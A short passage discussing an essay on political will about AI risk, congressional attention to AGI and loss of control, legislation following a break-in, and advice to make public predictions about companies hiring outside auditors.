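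Shortly before the break-in became public, the essay on political will predicted that people probably would not get a convincing enough warning in time. Its author had met officials who asked whether it was all hype, even after Anthropic's Mythos showed what it could do. According to a tracker the essay cites, 40 members of Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. The bills that followed the break-in suggest that the essay was somewhat too pessimistic about how much attention the issue would get.

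The author advises people who worry about AI to publicly predict specific events, so that others can judge who was right. The White House's deadlines offer an early chance to do this. People who think institutions are competent and people who think they are hopeless can both predict now how many companies will have hired an outside auditor by December 31.
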